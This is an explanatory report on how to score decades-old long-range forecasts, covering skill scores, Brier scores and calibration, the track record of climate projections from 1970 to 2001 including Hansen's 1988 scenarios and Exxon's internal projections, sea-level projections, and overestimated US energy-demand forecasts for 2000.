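# Long-Range Technical Projections and Expert Political Forecasts: Their Track Records and What They Mean for Forecasting Advanced AI

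## How can a forecast made decades ago be scored?

Long-range forecasting means predicting what the world will be like ten or more years ahead. Since at least the 1960s, planners have forecast populations and electricity supply, engineers have guessed when inventions would arrive, climate scientists have calculated how fast the planet would warm, and political scientists have asked experts which countries would build nuclear weapons. Many of the target dates have now passed, so a researcher with the original documents and a reliable record of events can check the forecasts. Governments, companies and researchers now plan around forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), many of which have target dates years away. The accuracy of earlier long-range forecasts is some of the little evidence available on how far to trust the AI forecasts.

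A forecast can come close by luck or because the question was easy, and it can miss because something outside the forecaster's subject changed. Scoring therefore starts with establishing exactly what the forecaster predicted and how he or she arrived at the number.

### What a forecaster commits to

Some forecasts come from physics-based models, which use known laws to calculate how a system such as the atmosphere responds to an outside influence. Others come from trend extrapolation, which continues a past rate of change. If a town has grown by 2% a year for thirty years, the forecast is that it will keep growing by 2% a year. The rest come from people who weigh what they know and name a figure or a probability. These may be domain experts, who work professionally on the subject, or superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their outstanding records in short-range forecasting tournaments.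 The two groups sometimes answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity in which 169 experts and superforecasters did so. In practice the methods mix, since modellers choose some settings by judgment and experts often reason from a trend.

A projection is a claim about what will happen if stated conditions hold. For example, a driver might tell a friend, "If I keep to 100 kilometres an hour, I'll be there in three hours." "I'll be there by six" would be an unconditional forecast. If roadworks slow her down and she arrives after six, the forecast was wrong, but the delay doesn't disprove the projection, because she didn't keep to 100.

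Climate models produce projections that are conditional mainly on forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre, caused for example by added carbon dioxide. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), argue that climate modellers cannot be expected to foresee emissions, which depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. They therefore score each old model twice, once on its projected warming over time and once on its projected warming per unit of forcing. The second score isolates the physics. It is fair to the modeller, but someone in 1988 who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be needed the emissions to be right as well. This kind of scoring can also let a forecaster blame any miss on changed conditions. The climate modellers cannot do so here because they wrote their conditions down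 in advance. Hausfather and colleagues included an early paper only if it gave both a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations behind them.

The date of the test matters as much as the conditions. A hindcast is a model run over a past period whose outcome is already known. If a gambler adjusts a betting system until it picks most of last season's football winners, that result is weak evidence that the system will work next season. Climate modellers face a milder form of this problem. They tune some settings that stand in for processes too small to compute, and Hausfather and colleagues point out that this tuning is not always independent of the hindcasts used to check the model.

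Information from the test data can leak into a model even when the training and test years are separate. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards that weather forecasts should meet before governments and funders pass them on to farmers. It describes a hypothetical team that trains a model on rainfall from 2000 to 2020 and tests it on 2021 to 2025. Because the team also used the later years to choose the model's inputs, the test data shaped the model, and its accuracy collapses in real use.

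### Scoring a quantity

The obvious way to score a forecast of a quantity, such as a temperature or a price, is by its error, the gap between forecast and outcome. High and low errors can partly cancel when averaged. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain, works through an example with ten daily temperature forecasts. They were only 0.8 degrees too warm on average, but the average size of the error was 2.8 degrees.

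Whether 2.8 degrees is good depends on how hard the temperatures were to predict. For that a scorer needs a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast should beat, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Skill measures how much smaller the forecast's error is than the baseline's:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has negative skill. In the guide's example, the baseline is the rule that each day will be like the day before. Over the last nine days, the rule's errors totaled 41 degrees and the forecasts' errors totaled 22, so the forecasts' skill was 1 − 22/41, or about 0.46.

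Whether a forecast made decades ago counts as good can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose that in 1980 a planner expected a town of 100,000 people to reach 150,000 by 2010, and it reached 160,000. The planner missed by 10,000 and a baseline of "no change" missed by 60,000, so the planner's skill against that baseline is 0.83. But if continuing the town's earlier growth would have given 155,000, that trend missed by only 5,000, and the planner's skill against it is minus 1.

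For this reason, a claim of skill means little without details of the baseline and the test data. Aitken and colleagues imagine a buyer choosing between two forecast suppliers, one claiming a 5% improvement over a baseline and the other 30%. The first tested its model on new data against a strong baseline, while the second used a badly built baseline and tested its model on the training data. The buyer picks the second and gets the worse forecasts. Hausfather and colleagues compared old climate models with a baseline of no change in temperature, which was easy to beat because temperatures rose for decades. No change was a more plausible forecast when the first models appeared, since scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling.

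Skill is a ratio, so it swings widely when the sample is small, and JWGFVR warns against reading much into it in that case. This is a problem for long-range forecasting, where few records are large.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasts that give a probability for a yes-or-no event are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it does not. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25.

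Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily and gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.21. If she rounds up to certainty, it is 0.30, a worse result. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Some older studies used rules that lacked it, so their forecasters could gain by misstating their beliefs.

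A separate test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them occur. The test needs many forecasts, since one event cannot show whether 30% was right. A forecaster can also pass it while knowing almost nothing. If ten of 100 countries will have a coup in the coming decade, a forecaster who knows only the base rate, the frequency of coups in a given period, can say 10% for every country. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.09, but she cannot tell which countries are more likely to have a coup. A colleague gives 40% to 20 fragile countries, of which eight have coups, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which two do. He is also calibrated, but he distinguishes high-risk countries from low-risk ones, which improves his score to 0.0675. Meteorologists call this ability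 resolution.

The example also shows why raw Brier scores can't be fairly compared between subjects. Anyone who knew how rare coups were could have scored 0.09 by always forecasting the base rate, even though that is much better than the 0.25 from constant fifty-fifty guessing. The skill formula corrects for this if Brier scores take the place of errors. Measured against the base rate, the first forecaster has a skill of 0 and the second has a skill of 1 − 0.0675/0.09, or 0.25.

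Even this comparison doesn't work for questions that are too easy or too hard, because no one can show an advantage on them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues therefore limited *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) to things that change rarely, but not extremely rarely, such as national borders.

A hindcast can mislead if the forecaster sees information from after the forecast date. Researchers often test AI systems as forecasters by asking them about past events and restricting their web searches to pages dated before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* by running searches for 393 settled questions with Google's date filter. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One such page was a missile database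 first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023.

They then gave 93 yes-or-no questions with such a leak to a language model whose training data ended before the questions opened. With no search results the model scored 0.244, about the same as answering 50% each time. It scored 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself. That is a skill of 0.56 relative to the model's own unaided forecasts, and all of it came from the leaked information. *Hindcast* (2026) proposes giving the model only a sealed archive of what existed on the chosen date. This would not work for a person asked today what she would have predicted in 1990, because she can't set aside what she has learned since.

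### Why the old exercises resist scoring

Luke Muehlhauser tried to grade forecasting studies from the 1960s and 1970s for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on its own long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that he could learn little of value from those older studies.

Many of the forecasts were worded too vaguely to grade. One from 1964 was that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", with no definition of "reliable". Another from that year was that a central store of data would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so that came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Others were exact enough to grade, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon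 dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Forecasters can make a vague statement gradable by naming judges in advance and forecasting their verdict, but this takes considerable resources, and the result is partly a forecast of the judges' behaviour.

Even exact forecasts can be hard to check, because the data may not exist. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers looking for the true figure found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. An agency may stop collecting a statistic, or change it, before a forecast comes due.

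Few of the forecasters stated how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Words such as "likely" are too imprecise to distinguish these cases, because readers take them to mean very different probabilities. Without numerical probabilities, evaluators can't calculate a Brier score or measure calibration.

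The exercises also lacked baselines. No one had polled ordinary educated people on the same questions at the time, and often no one had recorded what a simple trend line would have predicted. Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his tournaments for political experts, whose results he published in 2005, by offering fixed, exhaustive answers. He therefore knew how often a random guesser would be right, which is seldom possible with older studies.

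As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the makers and funders of even the most prominent forecasting exercises had never checked the results. A forecaster who expects no one to check in 25 years has little reason to decide carefully between 60% and 75%. Muehlhauser also could not identify what made some forecasters better than others, because hardly any studies had randomly assigned people to forecasting methods. Nor could he tell how far results on one kind of question carried over to the questions a grantmaker faces.

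Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts from researchers whose earlier work he thought unusually transparent. The study treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first occur in about a given year. This produced odd results for other kinds of forecasts, and Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

He reported a shortage of evidence about long-range forecasting, not evidence that it fails. He was looking for large, varied collections of forecasts, and he deliberately left aside studies confined to quantities with long statistical series or to a single narrow field. That largely excluded climate and energy projections, which are among the few long-range forecasts with numbers, dates and good data on the outcome. The shortage has eased only a little for human judgment on varied questions. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different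 time horizons*, an analysis of two public forecasting sites, notes that few people have made scored forecasts more than about a year ahead.

### The forecasts people remember

Without systematic records, people judge long-range forecasting by anecdote. Muehlhauser observed that writers who think it possible list old predictions that look prescient, and writers who think it hopeless list the blunders. Both lists can be accurate, but neither gives the proportion of hits, because no one has counted the forecasts that were dull, half right or forgotten. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky quotes the economist Tyler Cowen on this selection problem, warning against judging past thinkers by those who are famous because they got some big things right.

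The bias can go beyond exaggeration and make poor judgment look like skill. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang argue that correctly calling an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment, supporting this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters. Extreme events are rare, so a sensible forecaster seldom predicts one. People who overreact to weak signals predict them often, so they make up most of those who correctly predict one. For example, a commentator who forecasts a crash every year will be right in the year of the crash. Aitken and colleagues give the same warning with a flood model whose sellers advertise that it predicted the last three great floods, without mentioning that it had predicted ten.

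Scoring old forecasts fairly requires fixing the list of forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and counting false alarms along with hits. The forecasts must still be graded, and graders can disagree. Karnofsky looked at what three science-fiction writers had predicted and judged their record fine. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* describes how Luu, a blogger, took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that his own opinion of them could not influence the choice. He judged their record quite bad. Karnofsky and Luu differed over whom to include, and over how exact and how surprising a prediction must be to earn credit.

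### What a fair comparison needs

A climate model and a panel of political experts can be compared by skill, which measures how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline. Their raw errors are not comparable, because one is in degrees and the other in probabilities, and the questions differ in difficulty. For the comparison to work, each baseline must be the strongest simple rule available on the day the forecast was made. A trend line that uses later data would be unfair to the forecaster, and "no change" is too easy to beat when the quantity was already rising.

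The set of forecasts must also be complete, and the forecasts must predate the outcomes. Aitken and colleagues recommend lodging each forecast with a third party when it is issued and, if anyone later changes the definition of the event, publishing the score under both definitions. For decades-old work, the nearest substitute is a search with written rules for what to include, such as the one Hausfather and colleagues did for early climate papers. Projections need to be scored twice, once with the forecaster's own conditions and once corrected for the conditions that actually occurred. The first score shows planners how close the projection came to what happened, and the second shows physicists how well the underlying model worked.

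Sample size is harder to fix. A trend can take many years to stand out from ordinary fluctuation, and Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main results because ten years was too short. The 17 projections they did score were all tested against the same planet's climate and, for long stretches, the same years of weather. Similarly, when experts forecast the same thirty countries, a surprise in one country affects all their scores. A record of several hundred forecasts may therefore provide only a handful of independent tests, and a small difference in skill between two methods may depend on which few surprises happened to occur.

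## How close did the climate models of the 1970s to 2000s come?

Climate models have one of the best-documented records of any long-range projections. Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, and found that ten matched it. The number rose to fourteen when they accounted for differences between the forcing each modeller had assumed and the forcing that occurred. Some of the early models did well partly by luck, and the record is weaker for ice, individual regions and periods of only about a decade.

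### From added gas to warming

The Earth takes in energy as sunlight and loses it to space as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of that infrared, so when its concentration rises, less energy leaves than arrives. The gap is the forcing. For carbon dioxide the standard formula, in watts per square metre, is:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A doubling of carbon dioxide gives 5.35 × 0.693, or 3.7 watts per square metre, whatever the starting level. The rise from 370 parts per million in 2000 to 404 in 2016 gives 0.47 watts per square metre.

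The surface warms in response, giving off more infrared, until as much energy leaves the planet as arrives. Feedbacks amplify this warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker ground and sea that absorb more sunlight. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is called the equilibrium climate sensitivity, and the usual best estimate is about 3°C. The planet takes a long time to warm that much because the oceans absorb heat.

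The simplest models, energy balance models, do this accounting for the planet as a whole, with a climate sensitivity that the modeller takes from more detailed calculations. General circulation models divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate conditions in every cell. *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather, 2017) describes a general circulation model that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988. Its cells measured 8 degrees of latitude by 10 degrees of longitude, in nine layers.

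Neither type of model calculates how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so the modeller has to assume an amount. An error in the assumed forcing can cancel an error in the physics and make a faulty model look accurate.

### Seventeen projections, five temperature records

Hausfather and colleagues found 11 papers from before the early 1990s that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide. These papers contained 14 separate projections. The other three came from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The team scored each projection from its year of publication to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner, so no model got credit for years its makers had already seen.

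They used five records of observed warming, from NASA, the US weather agency NOAA, Britain's Hadley Centre, the research group Berkeley Earth, and the researchers Cowtan and Way. The models project air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature over the oceans, where the air warms slightly faster than the water. This difference makes the old models look about 7% too warm, and the old papers don't include the output needed to correct for it.

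For each projection, the researchers estimated a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed warming rates. If the interval included zero, they called the projection consistent with observations.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming. Four projected too much: a 1977 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, a 1981 paper by Schneider and Thompson, and two of Hansen's three 1988 scenarios. Three projected too little. The average skill score was 0.69, so the typical error was about a third of the error from assuming no change in temperature. The scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.93.

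A consistency test is lenient, because a wide interval includes zero more easily than a narrow one. Hausfather estimated in 2017 that the IPCC's 1990 projection warmed about 17% too fast and its 1995 projection about 28% too slowly, over somewhat different periods, yet both passed the test. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. has long objected that the projections of 1988, 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 can't all be right, since they disagree with one another. He is correct that they can't all be exact, but passing the test means only that the evidence does not rule a projection out. The skill scores are therefore a better measure of how close each one came.

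### Taking out the forcing: Hansen's three scenarios

To judge the physics alone, Hausfather and colleagues calculated what they call the implied transient climate response (TCR), the warming that would go with a doubling of carbon dioxide at the observed or modelled ratio of warming to forcing:

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing)

If forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre while the temperature rises by 0.5°C, the implied TCR is 1.85°C. The calculation leaves out volcanoes and solar changes, which would add sudden jumps. In practice the researchers fitted a line through all the years instead of using only the first and last years.

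Hansen's 1988 projections, which he presented to the US Senate that June, illustrate the formula. They are probably the most disputed projections in the field. Scenario A was a high extreme with exponential growth in emissions, B was "perhaps the most plausible of the three", and C assumed drastic cuts, with roughly constant forcing after 2000. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, gives the warming rate in each scenario from 1984, when the model runs began, to 2017. It also gives rough estimates of how the assumed forcing compared with the actual forcing up to 2012. The observed warming was 0.19 or 0.21°C a decade, depending on the record, and the table uses 0.20.

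| Scenario | Projected warming (°C per decade) | Warming relative to observed | Forcing relative to actual | Implied TCR relative to observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 1.65 | about 2 | about 0.8 |
| B | 0.28 | 1.40 | about 1.25 | about 1.1 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.80 | about 0.6 | about 1.3 |

The last column is the third divided by the fourth, because the figure of 3.7 appears in both the model's TCR and the observed TCR and cancels. Scenario C came closest on temperature but did worst on the ratio of warming to forcing. Hausfather and colleagues found the same reversal in their skill scores when they took forcing into account, with A rising from 0.38 to 0.81 and B from 0.48 to 0.79, while C fell from 0.66 to 0.28.

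The formula assumes that temperature keeps pace with forcing, which skews the ratio for A and C. In C, forcing levels off while the oceans are still warming in response to earlier forcing, so temperatures keep rising and the ratio comes out too high. In A, forcing rises so fast that warming lags behind, and the ratio comes out too low. B is the fairest test, and there the model warmed roughly a tenth too much for the forcing it received.

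That fits the model's climate sensitivity of 4.2°C, which is well above today's best estimate. RealClimate argues that cutting B's trend by 20 to 30% to correct the forcing gives 0.20 to 0.22°C a decade, almost exactly the observed rate. But if the forcing was 20 to 30% too high, the trend should be divided by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23°C, slightly above the observed rate.

Most of the excess forcing came from chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that also trap heat. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted those gases.

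The size of the error depends considerably on the starting year. Measured from its publication in 1988, Scenario B overstated the warming by about 54%. Hausfather's 2017 article put the excess at about 30%, because it measured from 1970 and so included 18 years that Hansen already had data for.

Patrick Michaels, of the Cato Institute, told Congress that Hansen's predictions were wrong by 300%, using a graph that showed only Scenario A. This was misleading because Hansen had called Scenario B the most plausible. Pielke made a more careful argument in a comment he reposted under *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), by Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study. He wrote that no one should fault Hansen for failing to foresee emissions, but that both realistic scenarios projected too much warming. Another commenter replied that a doctor who estimates the cancer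 risk from smoking one pack a day and from smoking two has not made a mistake if the patient smokes one and a half.

The reply defends the model, but Pielke's point still holds for anyone who took Scenario B as a temperature forecast, because they would have expected about 50% more warming than occurred. Schmidt works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, so he has a stake in how it is judged, though he and his co-authors published their data and code for others to check.

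### Models that were right by luck

Ten of the 17 projections matched observed warming, and 14 did after adjusting for differences between projected and actual forcing. The three that still failed were Scenario C from James Hansen's 1988 paper, a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell and a 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider.

Two errors offset each other in Mitchell's projection, which had one of the best scores on temperature, 0.91, but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. Mitchell and several others in the 1970s assumed that the surface warms at once to match the forcing, without the delay that the oceans cause, which gave too much warming. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which gave too little forcing. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection scored 0.84 on temperature but 0.51 on warming per unit of forcing for the same reason, and those of Benson (1970)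 and Wallace Broecker (1975) benefited from the same two errors. Four of the ten projections that matched on temperature therefore did so partly by luck.

Rasool and Schneider's model left out two physical effects, one in the upper atmosphere and one in the way water vapour absorbs sunlight. The resulting error did not cancel out, and the model projected far too little warming. Schneider identified the problem in 1975. He and Thompson redid the calculation in 1981, and the new projection scored 0.76 on temperature and 0.82 on the physics. The method allowed him to find and fix the fault decades before the outcome was known.

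One reader of Schmidt's article raised a different doubt about whether the models reproduce the planet's true TCR. The reader wanted the comparison to start around 1940, because studies covering that longer span put the observed TCR at about 1.3°C. Hausfather and colleagues compare models and observations over the same years, but this can't show that those years were typical.

### Would a trend line have done as well?

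The skill scores all compare the models with a forecast of no change, which is easy to beat. A trend line might have been harder to beat, depending on what forecasters could see at the time.

By 1970, global temperatures had been flat or falling for some decades, so a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have projected no warming or a slight cooling. Broecker opened his 1975 paper by predicting that "the present cooling trend will, within a decade or so, give way" to pronounced warming. In 1972 John Sawyer, of Britain's Met Office, had projected 0.6°C of warming by 2000, and the observed figure was between 0.51 and 0.56°C. Neville Nicholls, a climate scientist, wrote in *Nature* in 2007 that this was "perhaps the most remarkable long-range forecast ever made". Schmidt thinks its accuracy was partly fortunate, since Sawyer overestimated carbon dioxide and ignored other gases. But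 Sawyer correctly predicted that temperatures would start to rise, which a forecaster could not have done by extending the trend. UGA Extension's *How did those early climate predictions turn out* makes the same case for a 1967 calculation by Manabe and Wetherald, since the warming would have seemed very unlikely to someone who looked only at the temperature record of the time.

Forecasting no change in global temperature also worked fairly well over the record from 1850 to 2007, with an average error of only 0.18°C for forecasts 20 years ahead and 0.24°C for those 50 years ahead. It failed after 1970 because the world warmed by 0.85°C in 46 years.

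By 1988, a simple trend line was a harder benchmark for climate models to beat. The world warmed by about 0.17°C a decade from 1969 to 2000 and by about 0.18°C a decade from 1970 to 2016, so the pace was fairly steady. A forecaster in 1988 who drew a line through only the years since 1970 would probably have projected a similar rate. That is closer to the 0.20°C a decade that followed than Scenario B's 0.28°C, so Scenario B has negative skill relative to such a line.

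But that forecaster would have needed a reason to start the line in 1970, since a line drawn from 1940 would have risen much more slowly. Physics supplied the reason to ignore the earlier decades. Pielke (2010), in *Skill in Prediction, Part IIb, The Naive Prediction*, tested how far people agree on the obvious baseline by asking his blog's readers to extend a disguised series of global temperatures by any simple rule. The 14 usable answers varied widely, and their average rose only very slightly. A trend line also projects the same warming whatever people emit, so a government can't use it to estimate what cutting emissions would achieve.

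Statistical methods and climate models may forecast a single decade most accurately when used together. Fildes and Kourentzes (2010), who are forecasting specialists, recommended combining standard statistical methods with the structure of a general circulation model in *Validation in models of climate change and forecasting accuracy*. Suckling and Smith (2013), in *An evaluation of decadal probability forecasts from state-of-the-art climate models*, concluded that structural flaws still kept even the newest models from forecasting the climate realistically from decade to decade.

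### The oil company's projections

A second collection of old projections comes from Exxon, later ExxonMobil. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 temperature projections that also gave the forcing, or the carbon dioxide concentrations needed to calculate it. Company scientists modelled 12 of the 16 projections themselves, mostly with academic collaborators, and took the other four from outside researchers.

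The study used the method of Hausfather and colleagues to compare projections with observations up to 2019. Ten of the 16 projections matched the observed warming, and 12 matched on implied TCR. Their average skill was 0.67 on both measures, close to the 0.69 of the academic and government models. The best, from a 1985 paper, scored 0.99 on temperature. The worst, from 1977, projected too much warming and scored −0.49 on warming per unit of forcing, which means that assuming no warming would have been more accurate.

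The results again show how lenient the consistency test is, since a projection passes more easily if its maker states more uncertainty. An internal projection from 1982 narrowly failed despite a skill of 0.82. When Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table once, two of the 12 failed on temperature, and both were among the three without uncertainty bars.

These 16 projections are not independent of the other 17, because they cover mostly the same years and come from the same family of simple models. Two of the three researchers had advised on lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the old graphs against the temperature records. The documents add evidence that the result did not depend on who did the modelling, because a company with a business reason to hope for low numbers reported an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade.

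Both evaluations end before 2023 and 2024, which each set a global temperature record. Adding those years raises the observed trend, which would improve the scores of projections that were too warm, such as Scenario B, and worsen the scores of those that were too cool, such as the IPCC's of 1995. We can't tell from a few hot years whether the planet is now warming faster for each unit of forcing, because natural fluctuations can dominate a short period. More data reduce the uncertainty only slowly. When RealClimate (2011) compared Hansen's scenarios with observations up to 2010, the margin of error on the observed trend was 0.05°C a decade. Seven more years of data reduced it to 0.03°C.

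### Where on the planet, and how much ice

A model can project average global warming correctly but still get the regional pattern wrong. In *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989*, Stouffer and Manabe (2017) checked the regional pattern projected by a model they had helped to build almost 30 years earlier against the change in average temperatures from 1961–1990 to 1991–2015. Johnston (2017) reports in *Climate change computer model vindicated 30 years later* that the model had correctly projected that land would warm faster than nearby ocean, that the far north would warm most, and that the Southern Ocean would hardly warm at all. The Southern Ocean result was a surprise when the model first produced it. Observations agreed less well with the model's projection of very little warming in the northern North Atlantic.

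The researchers were assessing their own work, but the pattern is a harder test than the global average because it can be wrong in more ways. Finer regional detail is less reliable. A 2019 review by Veronika Eyring and colleagues lists errors that many models share, including a dry bias in the Amazon, a spurious second band of tropical rain in the Pacific, and waters that are too warm off the eastern edges of tropical oceans. Regional trends are also hard to score. Each place supplies only one observed trend, so testing whether the models' stated probabilities are right requires pooling places across the whole globe (RealClimate, 2013).

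The models failed more clearly on Arctic sea ice, which was shrinking faster than they projected. In its 2011 comparison, RealClimate judged the match between models and observations "not very good, and possibly getting worse", because the models were not sensitive enough.

The IPCC's 1996 projection of sea-level rise appears to have been accurate. Its best estimate was almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and satellites have since measured about 9, according to a 2025 comparison by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues, described in Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. Seas rose by around 1 millimetre a year for much of the twentieth century, and continuing that trend would have given 3 centimetres. The trend would have missed by 6 centimetres and the projection missed by 1, so the projection's skill against the trend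 is about 0.83.

But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only 1 centimetre short, the other contributions must together have been at least 1 centimetre too high, so the errors partly cancelled, as they did in Mitchell's 1970 temperature projection. Scientists in the mid-1990s knew little about how warm ocean water could melt the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and they expected Greenland's glaciers to flow into the sea more slowly than they have. Until the early 2000s, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal, assessments put Antarctica's contribution close to zero. Satellites that measure gravity and the height of the ice then showed sustained and growing losses.

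Newer projections have been tested over fewer years. Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, compared the IPCC's 2013 projections, which start in 2007, with satellite measurements up to 2022. The projected global average sea-level rise was 4.0 millimetres a year, and the observed rise was 3.7. After filtering natural fluctuations out of the observations, they found agreement within the 90% confidence interval over 96% of the ocean area. However, they chose among three filters partly by how small a gap each left between the observations and the projections, so part of the agreement may come from the choice of filter.

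Projecting how the ice sheets will change further ahead remains difficult. Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels* (2026) explains why for Antarctica, where most of the loss happens when glaciers slide off the land and float. The place where a glacier lifts off the seabed, its grounding line, often rests on a ridge with deeper ground behind it. If the line retreats past the ridge, warm water can flow in beneath the ice and speed up the retreat. Researchers have not mapped the bedrock precisely in many places, and they disagree about whether the tall ice cliffs left behind would collapse this century. The distant past suggests that ice sheets can respond strongly to warming. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) notes that between about 129,000 and 116,000 years ago, the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and seas were probably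 several metres higher than today.

Much of the disagreement between the old temperature projections and observations came from the assumed forcing, but for sea level in the coming centuries, the physics is the larger problem. In *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1* (2026), Nauels, Möller and colleagues ran seven simplified sea-level models with identical warming, so that only the sea-level calculations could differ. Under emissions close to those expected from current policies, the projected rise by 2300 ranges from 0.97 to 11 metres, and the Antarctic ice sheet is the largest source of the spread.

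## How well were energy demand and emissions forecast?

Most of the emissions in climate projections come from burning fuel, so the projections depend on estimates of how much energy people will use decades ahead and how much of it will come from coal, oil and gas. Those estimates have been much less accurate than the physics in climate models.

### How a small error grows

Most long-range energy forecasts multiply a few quantities together:

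energy use = population × income per person × energy intensity

Income per person means gross domestic product (GDP) per head. Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses for each unit of GDP, and it falls when machines become more efficient or when an economy moves from making steel to selling software. It also depends on prices, because people insulate their homes and buy smaller cars when fuel gets more expensive, and the forecaster has to guess how strongly and how quickly they will respond. Multiplying energy demand by carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy, gives emissions. Economists call the full formula the Kaya identity.

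When quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates roughly add. Suppose a country's population grows by 1% a year and its income per person by 2%. If energy intensity (energy used per unit of income) stays the same, energy use grows by about 3% a year and is 2.43 times as high after 30 years. If intensity falls by 2% a year, energy use grows by about 1% a year and is only 1.35 times as high. The first forecast ends up 80% higher than the second because of intensity alone, yet the first year or two of data would not show which was right.

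### Forecasts of the year 2000

This is roughly what went wrong in the United States. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, compared old forecasts of the country's energy use in 2000 with the outcome, about 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The Department of Energy had summarized dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, and the outcome fell at the very bottom of their range. Four that the researchers describe in detail were all far too high:

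| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Excess over actual |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute, 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| Department of the Interior, 1972 | 201 | 95% |
| Department of the Interior, revised 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, economists, 1979 | 168 | 63% |

The 1972 forecast assumed growth of 3.6% a year, about the rate of the previous two decades. Working backwards from the forecast gives a starting point of roughly 75 exajoules, from which actual growth was only a little over 1% a year. A forecast of no growth would have missed by about 28 exajoules, while the official forecast missed by 98, so its skill score against "no change" is below minus 2.

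For decades, American energy use had risen in step with GDP, and forecasters expected that to continue. In 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. Households and companies responded by using energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped rising in step with GDP. The economy also grew more slowly than forecasters had expected.

The oil shocks don't explain Hudson and Jorgenson's error, because they published after the first one. They assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual prices in 2000, yet projected over 60% too much energy use. Alan Sanstad, Koomey and a colleague found that models of this type matched actual energy use in 2000 only if they used prices several times higher than the actual ones. Correcting the forcing had improved most of the old climate projections, but correcting the prices did not fix the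 energy models, because they missed how much technology would change.

Some trends also could not continue indefinitely, because a share cannot exceed 100%. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr observed that the share of American energy used to generate electricity had grown by 2.6% a year, and he extended the trend to forecast a share of 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. Extended further, Starr's trend would reach 100% by about 2027.

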